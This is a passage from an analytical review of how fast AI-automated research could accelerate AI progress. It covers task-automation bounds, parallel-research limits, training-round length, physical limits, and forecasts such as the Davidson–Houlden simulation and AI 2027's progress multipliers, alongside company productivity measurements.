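The discussion so far has treated thinking as a single input that AI can supply in any amount. In practice, AI might do most of a researcher's tasks but fail at the rest. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* finds that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

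*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, turns these into an upper bound. If L is the number of human researchers and AI does a share a of the tasks, research capacity cannot exceed

L / (1 − a)^(1/(1−σ))

however many AI researchers there are. In this formula, σ measures how easily progress on one research task can make up for a lack of progress on another. With 90% of tasks automated and σ at 0.5, the limit is L/0.1², or 100 times what the people could achieve alone.

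The 100 is the product of two factors of ten. When σ is 0.5, the formula behaves as if research were a series of steps, each with its own team, in which a team ten times larger finishes ten times sooner. Once AI does nine tenths of the steps instantly, the series is ten times shorter. The people who used to do those steps can join the teams on the remaining tenth, which makes the remaining steps ten times faster. Amdahl's law gives only the first factor of ten because it leaves the remaining steps at their old speed.

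The limit is very sensitive to σ. Tadepalli considers values from 0 to 0.83, which at 90% automation give limits from 10-fold to about 760,000-fold. Reaching the limit takes a large supply of AI researchers. At σ = 0.5, 100 AI researchers for every human would raise research capacity 55-fold, and 1,000 would raise it 93-fold.

Tadepalli's model covers only the thinking part of research and leaves out computing power for experiments. If people limit the increase in thinking to 100-fold, the earlier formula, with equal weights and ρ = −0.2, gives only a 6-fold speed-up. The two limits together can therefore allow a much smaller speed-up than either would alone.

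Reducing the computing power each experiment needs doesn't raise the human bound, but automating more tasks raises it quickly. If AI's share grows from 90% to 96%, the bound at σ = 0.5 increases from 100 to 625. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling in the length of task AI can complete produces a change of this size. The estimate is based on how long skilled people took to do 96 tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it.

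That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. But Tadepalli attributes only 46% of the growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. If the supply of chips were fixed and nothing else changed, a doubling would take a little over nine months. In Tadepalli's simulations, the slow spread of automation to new tasks was the only obstacle to self-sustaining acceleration in 7% of cases. In 37%, the only obstacle was that AI researchers remained too expensive to run.

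The length of a task may be a poor guide to whether AI can do it. Some of the AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* expected that choosing what to work on would be harder to automate than doing the work. Two thought that AI could easily produce many ideas but would struggle to tell the good from the bad. An experienced researcher may reject an idea in a minute, and if AI cannot do the same, a longer task horizon won't help. A direct count of automated tasks would be a better guide. Anthropic has sorted its research into 378 kinds of task and rated how much of each AI does, but it has published only the totals.

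### Researchers working in parallel

A thousand times as many researchers may not produce a thousand times as much useful thinking, because some will repeat each other's work. Standard models allow for this by raising research effort to a power of 1 or less. At a power of 0.5, 100 times as many researchers make progress 10 times as fast, and 10,000 times as many make it 100 times as fast. Each added researcher helps less than the one before, but adding more always helps. Under Trammell's limit on parallel work, adding more stops helping once researchers can't divide the work any further.

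Experiments account for part of this limit. The calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't make each run finish sooner. Researchers also can't avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once. In Trammell's example, a model with 10 trillion weights, each either 0 or 1, would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, far too many even to store.

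Coordination also matters, because a million AI researchers need a million different plans worth pursuing, but copies of one model tend to share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

*AReaL-RSI* (2026) offers some early evidence that better organisation makes a group of AI agents more productive. It tested groups of agents on tasks that included speeding up small programs for graphics chips. When the agents had specialised roles and shared what they learned, their programs took 2 to 28% less time to run than those of agents working independently, and 1 to 34% less than those of agents that shared everything but had no special roles. Since the largest reduction was against the agents without roles, sharing without roles must have done worse than no sharing on at least one task. The experiment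 doesn't show how large a group can become before extra agents stop helping.

Making experiments use less computing power only partly raises this limit. A developer can run more of them at once, but an experiment that builds on another's result still can't start until the earlier one finishes. The wait gets shorter if the earlier experiment also takes less time, or if the chips run faster.

Trammell's three cases for the period after automation depend on how fast the limit rises. For example, suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months, and each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers. Suppose also that ideas get harder to find, so after each doubling, keeping the same pace takes 1.5 times as much effective research.

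- If the limit also doubles each time, every researcher remains useful. Each doubling takes 75% as long as the last, and the formula reaches infinity after two years.
- If the limit rises 1.7-fold each time, some researchers are idle. Each doubling takes 88% as long as the last, and infinity is a little over four years away.
- If the limit rises only 1.5-fold, the gains just offset the growing difficulty. Every doubling takes six months, no matter how many researchers are available.

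Nobody has measured which case applies to AI research. Trammell expects switching from people to AI to raise the limit sharply once, because new copies of a model don't need years of education and can start with everything the other copies know. Developers may eventually be able to make the copies think more differently from each other than people do. But after the initial jump, raising the limit further would itself take research, which would face the same constraints.

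## How short can one round of AI improvement become?

AI systems improve in rounds, with each better model helping researchers build the next. In his 2026 paper for Forethought, Toby Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, a term he borrows from population growth, where it can mean the average age of parents when their children are born. Shorter rounds let gains build on each other more often, so a minimum round length could limit how fast AI improves.

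### From one model to the next

For a language model, a round starts when researchers, human or AI, think of changes to the model, its data or its training method. They try these out on small models, train a large model with the changes that worked, and test it for ability and safety. The developer then uses the new model in the next round. Some steps overlap, because research can continue while a model trains.

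Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops, in which AI improves its own software, improves chip technology, or increases the number of chips. Training a new leading model takes about three months, which is the main delay in the software loop. Better chip technology takes many months to have an effect, because manufacturers must adopt it in their factories and then produce a stock of new chips. Adding factories takes years.

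Delays also vary within each loop. A factory can often start printing a new Nvidia chip design at once, but a new machine from ASML, which makes the circuit-printing equipment, has to be built and installed first. Ord puts the longest delay at decades, for a successor to today's most advanced printing method, and the shortest at seconds, for changes to a model's scaffolding, the software that gives it instructions and tools.

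Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, then chip research, and finally chip production. Once AI does all the work in a loop, progress may accelerate or slow down. Leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation, Forethought puts the odds of acceleration at roughly 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three loops. The odds rise as loops with longer delays are added.

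### Fixed rounds and shrinking rounds

Erdil models improvement as continuous, so every gain immediately helps produce the next. With all of world output invested in AI, his formula gave a first doubling in about 70 days and infinite output after 8 months. A three-month training run would take longer than the first doubling, and only two complete runs would fit into the 8 months.

Ord's model keeps the rounds separate. If Tₙ is the length of round n, the first n rounds together take

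tₙ = T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ

Capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if the total time stays below some finite limit, however many rounds there are, and capability eventually passes every finite level. If all rounds have the same length, only a finite number fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is finite at every date no matter how quickly the gains grow.

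The table compares two series that both start with a capability of 2. In the first, every round takes six months and squares the capability. In the second, each round takes half as long as the one before and adds only 1.

| Round | Fixed rounds: years elapsed | Capability | Halving rounds: years elapsed | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 256 | 3.5 | 5 |
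| 4 | 2 | 65,536 | 3.75 | 6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.3 billion | 3.875 | 7 |

The second series reaches infinity at year 4, because infinitely many rounds fit into the time before then, while the first never reaches it. The second series follows a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of computers every round and then run on the faster computers, so the next round takes half as long. Solomonoff's example has larger gains than the table but reaches infinity at the same date.

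Rounds also have to shrink quickly enough for their total length to stay finite. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their length approaches zero, but the total still grows without limit. About 12,000 rounds fit into the first ten years.

A shrinking doubling time is therefore not enough. In the fixed series, every round takes six months, but the second brings two doublings, the third four and the fourth eight. The average doubling time thus falls from three months to under a month, and it would keep falling towards zero.

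However, whether a process reaches infinity is a poor measure of its danger or speed, as one of Ord's own comparisons shows. In the first case, rounds take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, and each multiplies capability A by 2^A. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after four rounds, or just over two years, it has more than 600 digits. It never reaches infinity. In the second case, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability. Capability reaches infinity after about 100 years, but after 50 years it has risen by only about 69. The first process would hit any real limit on AI long before the second had achieved much.

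### Between exponential and hyperbolic

The usual equations skip over a kind of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. Ord's simplest example is

dA/dt = A·log(A)

which has the solution A(t) = A(0)^(e^t). The exponent itself grows exponentially, so economists and mathematicians call this double exponential growth. Starting at 10, capability rises to about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10²⁰ after three.

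This could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew, with productivity rising as the logarithm of the total. That requires a fairly precise balance, because slightly stronger feedback would again lead to infinite growth in a finite time, and even weak diminishing returns could end the acceleration. Rounds of fixed length don't require this balance, because any feedback that grows more than proportionally with capability then leads to growth that is faster than exponential but always finite.

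The inventor Ray Kurzweil, known for predicting a technological singularity, also preferred the version without infinity. A footnote in the forum version of Ord's paper quotes Kurzweil's objection that infinite knowledge is hard to get "from a finite world".

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reached a similar result with a different model. They kept the continuous equation but let AI research benefit from new capabilities only after a fixed delay. Any delay, however short, prevents capability from becoming infinite in a finite time. The logarithm of capability eventually grows by a constant factor over each delay. That factor equals the returns to research, which is the number of doublings of software efficiency that follow from one doubling of research effort. With returns of 1.39, which the paper takes from Chan and colleagues, and a delay of three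 months, the logarithm would grow about 3.7-fold a year. Halving the delay would raise this to nearly 14-fold. Li and colleagues describe their numbers as illustrations, not forecasts, but the comparison shows why the length of a round matters even if capability can't become infinite.

Accelerating progress is therefore weak evidence of a singularity. Suppose AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would grow about 310-fold in a year and still be finite at every date. Yet a forecaster might fit a hyperbola to the same three months and predict a date when capability becomes infinite. Ord also points out that no measurement over a limited period can show whether a singularity will occur, because that depends on what happens at capability levels nobody has reached.

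### When rounds stop shrinking

Ord considers it highly unlikely that rounds can get arbitrarily close to zero. What a minimum length does to growth depends on the gain per round. If each round adds a fixed amount, progress becomes linear. If each multiplies capability by a fixed factor G, progress becomes exponential, at a rate of

growth rate = ln(G) / shortest possible round

For example, if the shortest round takes a week and doubles capability, the doubling time is a week. If each round adds only 10%, the doubling time is a little over seven weeks. A minimum round length puts a ceiling on the growth rate only if G levels off, which it does not do in the fixed series above.

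Ord thinks a fixed factor is plausible, and describes how an explosion might then unfold. At first, AI improves exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises. From the outside, this could look like the start of a hyperbola. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, then levels off as AI approaches some limit on its capability.

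Progress could be very fast without ever becoming infinite. If AI made research ten times faster but never sped it up further, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord said that self-improvement probably won't start an intelligence explosion, though he did not rule it out.

### Which steps could take less time?

Amdahl's law applies to a round of improvement too. If a round takes ten weeks of design and experiments, thirteen of training and three of testing, doing the first part instantly still leaves sixteen weeks. To make rounds much shorter than that, developers would have to shorten training and testing.

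In their 2025 Forethought report on automated AI research, Eth and Davidson describe two ways to reduce the delay from training new models. The first is to improve AI without training a new model from scratch, through better scaffolding, better prompts or short additional training. The second is to use efficiency gains to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, a developer could cut a two-month run to 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model. They conclude that retraining would probably delay a software explosion rather than prevent it, but regard the question as open.

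Developers also choose how long to train. A longer run needs fewer chips at a time, and the wait is acceptable if the model will stay competitive for a year. If models go out of date within weeks, a shorter run is worth more, even if it produces a somewhat worse model. The three-month training time therefore partly reflects the current pace of progress and may not be a technical minimum.

Ord doubts that the quickest methods can go far on their own. A model that keeps redesigning its own scaffolding may find some improvements, but they would probably run out if the model itself never changed. This seems right for any single method, but there is little evidence on whether many such methods together could sustain progress between training runs.

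Training data could become another slow step. Developers now get much of their best data from people, but AI systems above human level would have to produce better data themselves, according to *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, published by Forethought. The paper argues that this would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it, because AI can already produce some data of superhuman quality through trial and error.

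### The cost of retraining

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson, estimates how much retraining would slow the acceleration of AI progress. Davidson thinks that without retraining, the efficiency of AI software would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled, though the number could be as low as two or above ten. With retraining, a developer also has to halve the length of training runs, which uses up one more doubling of efficiency. Acceleration therefore takes six doublings instead of five, or about 20% longer. Retraining slows the scenarios with the fastest acceleration most, because if one doubling would otherwise be enough, it raises the number to two.

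This calculation assumes that training runs have been getting shorter all along. Davidson also simulated a more sudden start, in which AI takes over research while a training run still takes 100 or 30 days. The table shows how many months the simulated software takes to reach infinity. The simulation in the last row also starts at a faster pace than the others.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 100 days | First run takes 30 days |
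|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining roughly triples the time an explosion takes if the first training run lasts 100 days, and doubles it if the run lasts 30 days. Davidson concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs have already become much shorter or methods that need no retraining turn out to be very powerful.

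Ord's argument implies that no simulation should reach infinity if a round has a minimum length. The simulations do so because they have no separate rounds. Half the computing power improves the software while the other half continuously updates the AI, so every gain feeds back immediately. Erdil made a version in which each new model starts from scratch. Davidson doesn't believe in literal infinity either, and the figures are better read as the time until progress becomes extremely fast. Even then, they could be too short if developers can't keep shortening training runs. Davidson warns that retraining would slow progress much more if training could not be spread across enough chips at once.

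### A doubling every day

The appendix to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates a theoretical maximum pace of AI progress. Effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency, has grown about tenfold a year, so a thousandfold increase has taken about three years. If effective compute doubled every day, the same increase would take ten days, about a hundredth of the time.

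More exactly, tenfold growth a year means a doubling every 110 days, so a doubling every day would be 110 times as fast as recent AI progress, which is already much faster than economic growth. A world economy growing at 3% a year takes 23 years to double, over 8,000 times as long as a day. Effective compute and economic output measure different things, but if anything close to one doubling a day is possible, the length of a round would not keep AI progress near the pace of the economy.

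The main evidence for a daily doubling comes from improvements made after training, such as better prompts and tools. Developers could add and test some of these within a day, and Epoch AI has estimated that selected ones were equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in effective compute. For chip production, Forethought points to fruit flies, whose population, including their brains, can double within days. The case for chip technology is weaker still. The argument is that if factories could make chips in a day, there would be no obvious reason for the technology to improve more slowly.

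This shows that a single improvement can be both large and quick. To sustain a doubling every day, AI would have to find another such improvement each day. Forethought expects returns from these improvements to diminish, after which the time needed to train new models would become the limit. Regulation and other human obstacles could also slow the pace.

The factor of a hundred is also not a firm upper limit, because it follows from choosing a doubling time of one day, and doublings could be faster if AI found better improvements. Forethought presents the factor as a theoretical possibility and says the fastest achievable speed is hard to estimate.

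### Running out of room

A higher maximum speed of AI progress makes little difference if AI reaches its physical limits before progress gets that fast. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that about 12 orders of magnitude of improvement remain in software, 6 in chip technology and 5 in chip production on Earth. The table converts each estimate into doublings, and shows how long those doublings would take if that area were the only source of progress.

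| Source of progress | Orders of magnitude | Doublings | At tenfold a year | At a doubling a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 40 | 12 years | 40 days |
| Chip technology | 6 | 20 | 6 years | 20 days |
| Chip production on Earth | 5 | 17 | 5 years | 17 days |

Even all three together would last less than 80 days at a doubling a day. A year of daily doublings would require 110 orders of magnitude, far more than any of these estimates allow.

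The software figure is the least certain. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, start from the roughly 10²⁴ calculations a human brain performs over a lifetime of learning. They assume that training a future model will take 10²⁹, five orders of magnitude more. Closing that gap would only match the brain's efficiency, and they think better data and algorithms could add another 4 to 12 orders. The total is 9 to 17 orders, with a midpoint of 13, slightly above the figure in the table. Much of this estimate depends on a guess about how far the brain is from the best possible learner. It also assumes that a calculation in a computer is as useful as one in a brain.

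The estimate for chip technology has a firmer basis. Today's chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, and Epoch AI estimates that current kinds of chips could become 200 times more efficient. Further gains would require new kinds of chips. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. A chip that operated at this limit and erased about ten bits per operation could perform 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, over a million times more than today's chips. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might go beyond this.

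To estimate how far chip production could grow, Davidson and colleagues consider how much energy AI could use. AI chips consume perhaps 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, so their share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase total energy use about 3,000-fold. Multiplying the two gives a factor of 300,000, a little over five orders of magnitude. Capturing all of the sun's energy in space would add about nine more orders of magnitude.

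Davidson's estimates also suggest how fast progress could get before software runs out of room to improve. A hundredfold increase in pace is between six and seven doublings of the pace. If each of those takes five doublings of software, the increase would take about 33 software doublings. If each takes six, because of retraining, it would take about 40. Software has room for about 40, so progress would become a hundred times faster only as improvements ran out. At the low end of the range, with room for nine orders of magnitude of improvement, the pace would rise at most 32- to 64-fold. But if full automation immediately made progress ten times faster, reaching a hundredfold increase would take only another 17 to 20 software doublings, leaving about half the room.

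These calculations probably overstate the speed, because they assume constant returns to research, and returns would fall as software approached its limits. Forethought considers it fairly plausible that a software explosion would slow after only about a thousandfold improvement, or ten doublings. In that case, the same arithmetic implies that the pace would rise only three- to fourfold. Further acceleration would have to come from chips, where each round of improvement takes many months or years, unless AI had already found ways to build factories much faster.

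## How large a speed-up of AI research is forecast, and how large has it been so far?

Forecasts of how much AI will speed up AI research range from a few times to a few thousand times. Some of that spread is real disagreement, and some arises because forecasters use different baselines. The overall gains AI companies have reported so far are in single digits, and most concern coding or self-rated productivity rather than the pace of research.

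### A simulated explosion

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, simulates what happens once AI can do all the research at an AI company. They define this as the ability to replace every researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. A company with 1,000 researchers would then have 30,000 AI researchers doing the thinking of 900,000 people. In the simulation, the company gets no more chips and never pauses to check that the new systems are safe.

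The simulation has four uncertain inputs, and each run draws a value for each of them at random from these ranges.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for software to improve, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of pace from doubling the number of researchers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

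Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is that 900 times as much thinking, from 30 times as many researchers thinking 30 times as fast, would speed up software progress only eightfold, because experiments wouldn't increase with it. One of their methods is a formula that raises thinking speed to the power 0.5 and the number of researchers to the power 0.3. The extra speed alone then gives a speed-up of 5.5 times, the extra researchers alone give 2.8, and both together give 15. Extra copies of the AI add less than extra speed because they partly repeat each other's work. Surveys of researchers suggested a speed-up of 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

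This formula sets no ceiling on what thinking can achieve with fixed computing power. With the ceiling of about 30 discussed earlier, the same workforce would speed up progress about 7.5-fold instead of 15-fold. That is close to the median they chose, so this ceiling would not much change the start of the explosion.

After the initial jump, software improves in doublings. A doubling here means any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies on the same chips, and recent software has doubled about every three months by this measure. The simulation calculates the length of each doubling from the one before:

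next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/R − 1))

R is the returns to research and p is the last input in the table. Each doubling takes less time than the one before if R is above 1, and more time if R is below 1. R falls by a fixed amount with every doubling and reaches zero when software has no room left to improve.

With the median inputs, the first doubling takes about 11 days and the second takes 97% as long. R drops to 1 once a sixth of the available room for improvement, or about two orders of magnitude, has been used, and progress slows from then on. The feedback therefore adds little to the initial eightfold jump in the median case. It adds much more at the top of the range, where R is 3.6 and each early doubling takes about 86% as long as the one before.

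The results give the chance that software alone compresses several years of AI progress into a short period.

| Progress, at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

These are years of overall AI progress, and Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to computing power. Making three years of overall progress in one year therefore requires six years of software progress in that year, and an initial 8-fold speed-up in software progress is a 4-fold speed-up in overall progress. They conclude that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times faster and might be more than 10 times faster, but would not be 30 times faster without a major change in how AI works.

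Including the time needed to retrain models hardly changes the odds, because retraining dampens both the acceleration and the later slowdown. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32% in a version where AI speeds up research gradually over five years. That version also assumes higher returns and more room to improve, since it starts from today's less advanced software.

All of these odds apply only if AI takes over the research completely, either before the simulation starts or, in the gradual version, over its first five years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a pilot study from August 2025 in which experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) estimated the chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, whether or not AI had taken over the research. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

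### How much of the result is guesswork?

In an online discussion, a reader objected that the paper bases a lot of formal modelling on very little evidence. One of the paper's guesses is that better data could make learning 3 to 300 times more efficient than it is in people, and the reader asked why the figure could not be 3,000 or 3 million.

Davidson replied that the model takes only four lines of code, so anyone can see how each guess affects the result or try other guesses. Leaving out the calculation would not have made the guesses better. He agreed that the room for improvement was especially uncertain, since part of the estimate came from people's guesses, and that his range was probably too narrow. A wider range would make very large explosions more likely.

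The objection weakens some results more than others. Three years of progress correspond to about three orders of magnitude of effective compute, which is half of even the lowest guess at the limit, so the chance of getting that far depends mostly on the initial speed-up and the returns to research. The claim that progress won't be 30 times faster depends almost entirely on the guessed limit, because thirty years of progress would take about thirty orders of magnitude.

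The returns to research have more data behind them, but the median of 1.2 depends on five adjustments. Epoch AI's work on computer vision gave 1.4. Davidson and Houlden doubled this because better training also makes AI more capable, then raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after training. They cut it to 3 because experiments would no longer grow, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer make discoveries by moving to larger hardware, and to 1.2 because ideas get harder to find. Without the doubling for capability, the median would be about 0.6, and software progress would slow from the start. Without the correction for hardware, it would be about 2.1.

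Other evidence does not narrow the range much. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates the returns for computer vision, language models, and game-playing systems that learn by trial and error. These estimates also fall on both sides of 1.

The surveys behind the initial speed-up are small. In one, an interviewer asked five researchers how much faster overall progress would be if they had 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. When the interviewer asked the same researchers about separate sources of improvement, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers multiplied to 14, almost three times that mean.

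### Multipliers in the thousands

The scenario *AI 2027* assumes much larger speed-ups. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, gives each stage of AI a progress multiplier. This is the number of weeks a company would need without recent AI to match the software progress it makes in one week with it, assuming little growth in computing power in either case. In the discussion of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Kokotajlo and Lifland explained that the multiplier covers everything researchers and engineers at AI companies do to make AI better at research.

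| Stage | Multiplier | Years people alone would need to reach the next stage | Forecast time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 | 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | 2 months |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | |

A superhuman coder writes and runs experiments at least as well as the best engineer and 30 times faster, but people still choose most of the experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland think coding would go about 100 times faster, but their multiplier is only 5 because people would still wait for results and discuss what to try next. A superhuman researcher matches the best person in every part of the work, and a superintelligent one is far better.

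They estimated the multiplier of 25 in three ways. Adding up guesses about separate improvements gave 417, which they set aside because it felt too high. The other two methods gave 26 and 24.

The estimate of 26 starts with AI researchers who are 30 times faster but have a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of thought. In a poll of six researchers, the median guess was that a tenth of the computing power would slow them to 60% of their usual speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, since leading companies rely more on large experiments, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth, which gives a speed-up of about 7. Extrapolating from the poll's 60% would have given about 14. They multiplied the 7 by 3 for the larger number of researchers and by 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best, then cut the result by about half because copies of one model share blind spots.

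The estimate of 24 comes from the answers of the same five researchers whom Davidson and Houlden used, doubled to convert overall progress into software progress and then multiplied by the same 2.5. The two forecasts share some evidence, so their rough agreement about the start of the explosion is not independent support.

The multipliers above 100 depend on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from their results. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that if this skill did not improve, limited hardware would cause sharply diminishing returns. But in their survey of eight AI researchers, the estimated gain from having only the best people was about sixfold, of which better choice of experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25. They see no sign that the returns to better taste drop off sharply among the best people, and think that AI at the limits of intelligence could gain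 a factor of 1,000 or more from better choice of experiments alone.

They define the superintelligent researcher as being twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median, measured in doublings. If the best human is 3.25 times as good as the median at choosing experiments, the superintelligent researcher is 3.25 squared, or about 10.6, times as good as the best human, which is close to the tenfold step from 25 to 250. The survey covered only differences between people, so it can't show whether the pattern continues beyond human ability. The gains from choosing better end once a researcher always picks the best available experiment, although such a researcher might still think of experiments that nobody else would.

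Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* works out what a 2,500-fold speed-up might take. AI could choose experiments 10 times better, learn 5 times more from each, avoid the bugs that waste half of them, and use 25 times less computing power per experiment. Each would be a remarkable achievement. These improvements may also conflict, because an experiment 25 times smaller will often teach researchers less.

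Multipliers of 250 and 2,000 exceed both the ceiling of about 30 from fixed computing power and Forethought's theoretical maximum of about 100. However, the multiplier compares AI with people working on the same problems at the same time, not with today's rate of AI improvement, and those problems get harder. By the last stage in the forecast, people alone would need 95 years for one step, so growth could be moderate, and a cap on growth rates could hold, even with a multiplier of 2,000.

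Adding the medians gives about 118 years for people to complete the three steps, which are forecast to be finished in 13 months. The average speed-up is therefore about a hundredfold, and most of the speed-up beyond that comes in the last few months. The figure of 95 years is also very uncertain, since its 80% interval runs from 2.4 years to a million.

### A slower revision

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) replaced these forecasts eight months later. The new model calculates how much AI speeds up research along each simulated path. It allows for growth in computing power and treats experiments as a separate input to research. It also uses the speed at which AI has passed through the human range in other skills to estimate how quickly AI acquires research taste.

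In the *AI 2027* forecast, each doubling of the multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the last. With Lifland's median settings in the new model, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last if only research taste improves. Doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in *AI 2027*.

The change affects when the multiplier becomes very large more than whether it does. Going from 25 to 2,000 takes a little over six doublings. If each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, together they take three times as long as the first. If the ratio is 1.2, they take almost eleven times as long. The growth still has no fixed ceiling short of the limits of intelligence.

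The new model also moves the median date of a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years come from a smaller speed-up before that stage, partly because the old calculation left out diminishing returns and contained an error. Counting experiments as an input adds another year. Lifland thinks the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence could be somewhat faster than the model predicts, because the model leaves out automated chip design and production. He puts the chance of completing that step within three years at 60%, compared with 43% in the model.

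These dates depend heavily on a few uncertain settings. One controls whether each doubling in the length of tasks AI can do comes more easily than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing this setting alone can move the forecast date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The note argues that rough estimates of how much AI speeds up work would narrow the forecast more. Kokotajlo would also prefer to extrapolate from measurements of AI's effect on coding speed, if researchers had made them regularly for several years.

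### What the companies have measured

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects some of the available measurements.

| Measure | Result | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's own estimates of their productivity gain, April 2026 | about 4 times | Anthropic |
| Technical workers' own estimates of their productivity gain, May 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times | METR |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | about 8 times | Anthropic |
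| Research decisions on which the model Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers, April 2026 | 64% | Anthropic |

A controlled trial by METR in 2025 found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI tools, yet tended to overestimate how much the tools helped. The trial tested early-2025 tools, so it is weak evidence of how fast developers work with 2026 tools. It is still a reason to discount self-reports, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers the fourfold figure very likely too high.

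Lines of code can mislead for a different reason, since an engineer who merges eight times as much code may be writing tests, tools and minor features that were not worth the effort before. The comparison of research decisions comes closest to measuring taste. Claude models released in 2025 beat the human researchers half the time, so 64% is a clear improvement, but the win rate doesn't measure how much better the winning decisions were.

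The largest figure is a speed-up of about 52 times, which Anthropic's models reached in April 2026 on a narrower test, a single code-optimisation task. But in its system card of September 2026, a safety and capability report that accompanies a model, the company found no sustained doubling of overall progress that it could attribute to AI.

These results are compatible because a code-optimisation score compares a program before and after the model works on it, and a person might have found many of the same improvements more slowly. The task also suits AI unusually well, because the model can run the program and see at once whether a change helped. Similarly, in the system cards that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reviews, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but have low success rates on complex debugging.

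Even if a 52-fold gain is real, the overall gain is smaller when it covers only part of the work. If AI can improve only one of two equally expensive parts, the total cost can't fall by more than half. Cunningham and his co-authors call the result a growth spurt, in which progress is rapid while AI improves the parts it is good at, then stalls when the other parts make up most of the cost.

AI can take over a quarter of a laboratory's research without doubling its pace. Anthropic's index of work led by AI stood at 26% in August 2026. If that share of researchers' time fell to zero and nobody used the time saved for other work, research would go 1.35 times faster. If researchers moved to the remaining work, the formula for automated tasks used earlier, with an elasticity of 0.5, gives a maximum gain in research capacity of 1 divided by 0.74 squared, or about 1.8 times. This leaves out the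 help AI gives on work that people still lead, so the true gain could be larger.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors built the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* to work out when AI progress would accelerate without more people or chips. Better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better software. Progress accelerates on its own if the product of three responses is greater than 1:

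(software's response to research effort) × (effort's response to capability) × (capability's response to software)

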